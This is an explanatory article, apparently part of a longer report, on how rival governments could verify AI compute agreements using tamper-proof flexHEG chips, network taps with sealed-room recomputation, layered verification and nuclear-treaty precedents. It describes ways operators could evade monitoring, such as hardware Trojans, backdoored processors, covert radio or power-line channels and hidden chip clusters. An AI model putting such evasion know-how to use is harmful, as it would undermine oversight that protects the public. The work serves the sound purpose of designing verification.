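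The guarantee processor could also enforce the limit by stopping the run. To keep the rules current, it might require new firmware every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Under an international agreement, several key states or a large majority of members would have to sign each update, so Washington could not change the rules for Chinese chips on its own. But a government with a veto could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

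Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to arrive at a common design. The quickest is to adapt an existing one, such as Caliptra, after experts from all sides have reviewed every choice in it. But governments that remember Dual_EC may fear a weakness too subtle for reviewers to find. Governments could instead design the device together from the beginning and make each engineer justify each decision. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially useful for the enclosure, because a physical barrier, unlike some software, can't be mathematically proven to work.

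If the two sides can't work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had it too. But either government could disable the device by making its own processor misbehave. Both would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, though each could build an enclosure, with one nested inside the other.

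A good design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc in the factory at all times. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and random draws would assign chips to testing laboratories and devices to customers. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000, try to break into it, and compare detailed images of its circuits with the design.

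If each device has a 0.1% chance of being sampled and someone slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance is over 99%, so this test works well against anyone trying to equip a large secret training cluster. It is much weaker against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and that one device is unlikely to be sampled.

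Petrie and colleagues expect development to take several years. The enclosure is probably the hardest part, since it must withstand a government that owns the device and can practice on other units. Early versions might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras. Even a perfect flexHEG could not detect how someone intends to use a result. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

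### Letting each side bring its own equipment

The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends giving up on building complex chips that rivals would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a Trojan by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the circuit layout the same and is unlikely to be visible even under an electron microscope. Nuclear specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty would trust, and according to the paper they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

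In the paper's design, both governments have to trust only parts that they can inspect fully. One such part is a fiber splitter, in which fused strands of glass divide the light from one cable between two. At the data center in Shanghai, a check would go roughly like this:

1. A splitter copies all traffic between a group of a few hundred AI chips and the outside. An American network tap computes hashes of the copy and sends out only the hashes.
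2. Another splitter gives the Chinese operator the same hashes. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Chinese equipment then retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing or light, and the Americans check that the hashes came through unchanged.
3. The operator stores the traffic and a list of the jobs that produced it.
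4. Later, the Americans choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator delivers the matching traffic to a sealed room in the same data center.
5. In that room, three separate computers, one each from China, the United States and a third party, rerun the jobs and check them against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

The hashes would expose any later change to the stored traffic. The operator also would not be able to hide a job by leaving it off the list, since the tap records traffic from undeclared jobs too. This makes tap records much stronger evidence than the operator's own logs.

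Rerunning a job takes powerful AI chips, which the Americans might not trust. A small device of their own could give such a chip the job's inputs, withhold the result that the operator claimed, and compare the two results itself. A compromised chip could not simply repeat the claimed result, because it would never receive it.

A rerun can also give a different result even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers at each step. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. The operator therefore has to record these details so that the computers in the sealed room can reproduce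 the rounding.

The paper calls for a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Engineers have yet to show that they can meet these targets. Amodo's pilot covers part of the design, but nobody has yet built the paper's preferred filter for hidden messages, a fixed circuit without software. Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models because the chips exchange far more data, so taps may have to surround a whole cluster or record only samples.

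An operator might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. The paper considers it realistic to limit such channels to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. One kilobit per second is 125 bytes per second, or about 31 tokens of text at four bytes per token. That is enough for one secret conversation with a model, but far too little to secretly serve thousands of users. Copying a 2-terabyte model at that rate would take about 500 years.

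The sealed room needs stricter protection because foreign equipment handles the operator's secrets there. An American computer could be rigged to return a wrong verdict, and Washington would learn one bit of information from the resulting disagreement. One bit is far less information than a model contains, but it could reveal, for example, whether a military project uses the data center. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such faults they will tolerate.

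### How many jobs to check

The sampling formula from the discussion of data center standards also gives the chance *P* of catching a cheater here, with *f* as the share of false jobs and *n* as the number of random checks:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share of false jobs | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% |

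The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger data center doesn't need more checks. Suppose the one in Shanghai runs 50 million jobs a month, and rerunning a job in the sealed room takes ten times as much computing as the original. Then 3,000 checks use as much computing as 30,000 ordinary jobs, or 0.06% of the month's work.

Small violations become risky if they continue. With 3,000 checks a month, an operator who falsifies one job in 10,000 has a 26% chance of being caught within a month and a 97% chance within a year. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than the gain. If a government would lose five times what it hoped to gain, any chance above 20% is enough to deter it.

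The table's figures hold only if inspectors recognize every false job they check. If they recognize only half, 3,000 checks have a 78% chance of finding a one-in-1,000 violation, instead of 95%. Hardware errors can also cause false alarms. If they prevent one honest job in 100,000 from reproducing, a year of such checks has a 30% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Governments therefore need an agreed procedure for the first mismatch, such as a second rerun and a request for an explanation, before anyone alleges a violation.

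Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a job correctly without revealing the data or the model's weights. One system that the working paper cites needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one chip would take 28 days to produce 3,000 proofs, which a government could easily manage. But the largest models are many times bigger, and such proofs can't yet exactly reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

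### RAND's six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement without the others. With several layers in place, neither flexHEGs nor taps have to catch every violation alone.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
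|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chip did | Untrusted makers; serious flaws may require new chips |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | Unfinished methods of analysis; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors and recomputation | Power use and reruns of sampled work | Operators may fake data; needs a separate trusted cluster |
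| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can hardly check the findings |

Baker and colleagues treat flexHEGs as closely related to network taps, because a separate device watches what goes in and out of the AI chip. The working paper's design uses two layers, combining taps with recomputation. Neither approach depends on the AI chip's own security features, and the RAND group is pessimistic about those features. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Replacing 4 million H100s because of a flaw would cost about $120 billion for the chips alone.

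Several mediocre layers can add up to a strong system. If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88% of the time. In practice, the layers share some weaknesses. Corrupt guards, for example, could let an operator tamper with taps, sensors and flexHEGs in the same building.

Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start with them. The technical layers will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and his coauthors judge that states can't verify rules on data center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan also needs purpose-built verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests.

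| | FlexHEGs | Taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories | Simple optical parts, the sealed room and the guards |
| Works with existing AI chips | Only in early, less secure versions | Yes, by design |
| Can stop a forbidden job | Yes, if the parties want this | No |
| Time needed | Several years | Weeks or months to deploy is the target |

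Taps and recomputation look like the better first investment for rival governments. They can test both on hardware they already have, and if either method fails, they won't be left with millions of chips in useless enclosures.

### What nuclear powers tested together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers.

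In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet specialists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and about a month later American specialists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. They compared the two methods on the same explosions. A 1990 protocol allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December. The governments shared access to their test sites and measurements of the blasts, but not their bomb designs. The host could use equipment to keep the other side's cables from picking up details of the weapon.

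The United Kingdom and Norway began working in 2007 on how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. British officials could not legally tell Norwegians how a warhead works, so the two countries swapped roles in a 2009 exercise. Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector, with a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the warhead. Engineers from both countries also built an information barrier, a device that measured radiation inside a closed box and showed only a green or red light.

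The sealed room in the Shanghai example is an information barrier for computing. American and Chinese engineers could copy the British and Norwegian method by testing such a room with a small open-weight model and swapping the roles of operator and inspector. Leaking the model would do no harm because anyone can already download it.

Other parts of these precedents carry over less well. Norway and Britain are allies. A warhead stays the same during an inspection, whereas a data center runs new software all the time. The computers in the sealed room would also be much more complex than a radiation detector. In 1988 the Americans and Soviets already had a signed treaty and only needed to agree on how to check it.

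*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for testing before a treaty. The group spent two decades developing methods that governments later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for that pace, so Daley recommends short rounds of tests, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

Even with better instruments, governments must still decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither government based its number on seismology. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

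### What American and Chinese researchers can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for work that rivals could do together without endangering themselves. It considers four risks: joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation.

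Network taps are relatively safe for rival governments to share, because a better tap doesn't make a model more capable, and engineers can test one without a valuable model or any military data. Tests of whether a model could help build biological weapons are much riskier to share, because they may contain sensitive information about the weapons.

FlexHEGs are a harder case. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could put a backdoor into jointly developed infrastructure, and a jointly designed guarantee processor would be an obvious place for one. The risk is smaller if the two sides share only the specification and each builds its own processor.

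Rival governments have shared security technology when it was simple and both gained from it. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed planes with agreed sensors over one another's territory, and the observed country could inspect the plane first or supply its own. But agreeing on equipment did not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2020 or Russia from following in 2021.

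American and Chinese scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026), by Chinese, American and other authors, examines how to turn AI policy goals into claims that the other country can check. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. Interviews with staff would fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and taps or flexHEGs under infrastructure.

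Shih and colleagues also discuss how to make the research itself trustworthy to both countries. Their paper shows that specialists from both countries can write down a common agenda, but it doesn't commit either government to anything. They say practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with authorities and industry.

China limits the sharing of unpublished vulnerabilities abroad. These limits would hinder a joint red team unless the project built its own taps and counted as their maker under the rules, or the Chinese government granted an exception.

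### Secrets, hidden chips and the power to switch off

Daley doubts that a monitoring system can reveal only what its designers intend. Even if each report contains only the words "below the limit", a series of them shows how often a laboratory starts a large run. Combined with power consumption, job advertisements and satellite images, the reports might reveal when the next model will be ready. The other government can also store them and analyze them years later with better AI. An operator who fears this will release less data. Inspectors will then be less certain and ask for more access, so better technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

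His proposed remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the inspected country check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The design with taps partly allows this, because the operator sees every hash and verdict that leaves the building. The operator could also release the hashes in batches, so their timing reveals less about the work. Daley accepts that some leakage will remain, and nobody has shown that such filtering works against a determined state. Governments would have to judge whether the leakage is worse than not knowing what their rival is training.

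Undeclared chips are a more serious problem, because no tap or flexHEG monitors them. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will exploit the weakest part of the system. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a secret job in a declared data center but a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center, a sensible cheater would build the hidden one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention went to chips already under control. Its authors, Koopmanschap and Barten, expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller clusters become enough for dangerous work. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other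 4.5 million, or 22%, had no identified owner, although many probably belong to ordinary smaller companies.

The best way to deal with hidden chips is to track new ones from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip to a monitored building, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chips, factories and data centers, with random visits to check it. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, which it may find harder to accept than a tap on a cable. For chips already in circulation, governments would depend mostly on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

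Some people will object less to the inspections than to the power a flexHEG would give whoever controls its rules. That party could shut down a rival's companies or block uses of AI that a government dislikes. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute could invite serious abuse. They answer that several major states would have to approve each rule, and that a flexHEG without enforcement would give governments no new coercive power. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would exempt ordinary users.

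Requiring several states' signatures protects those states. It does much less for a country like Malaysia, which may have many of the chips but no say, or for citizens whose governments all want the same restriction. Verification without enforcement avoids most of this danger, since a network tap can report a forbidden training run but cannot stop it. The inspecting government would then have to respond with diplomacy or sanctions, and a fast training run might finish before either worked.
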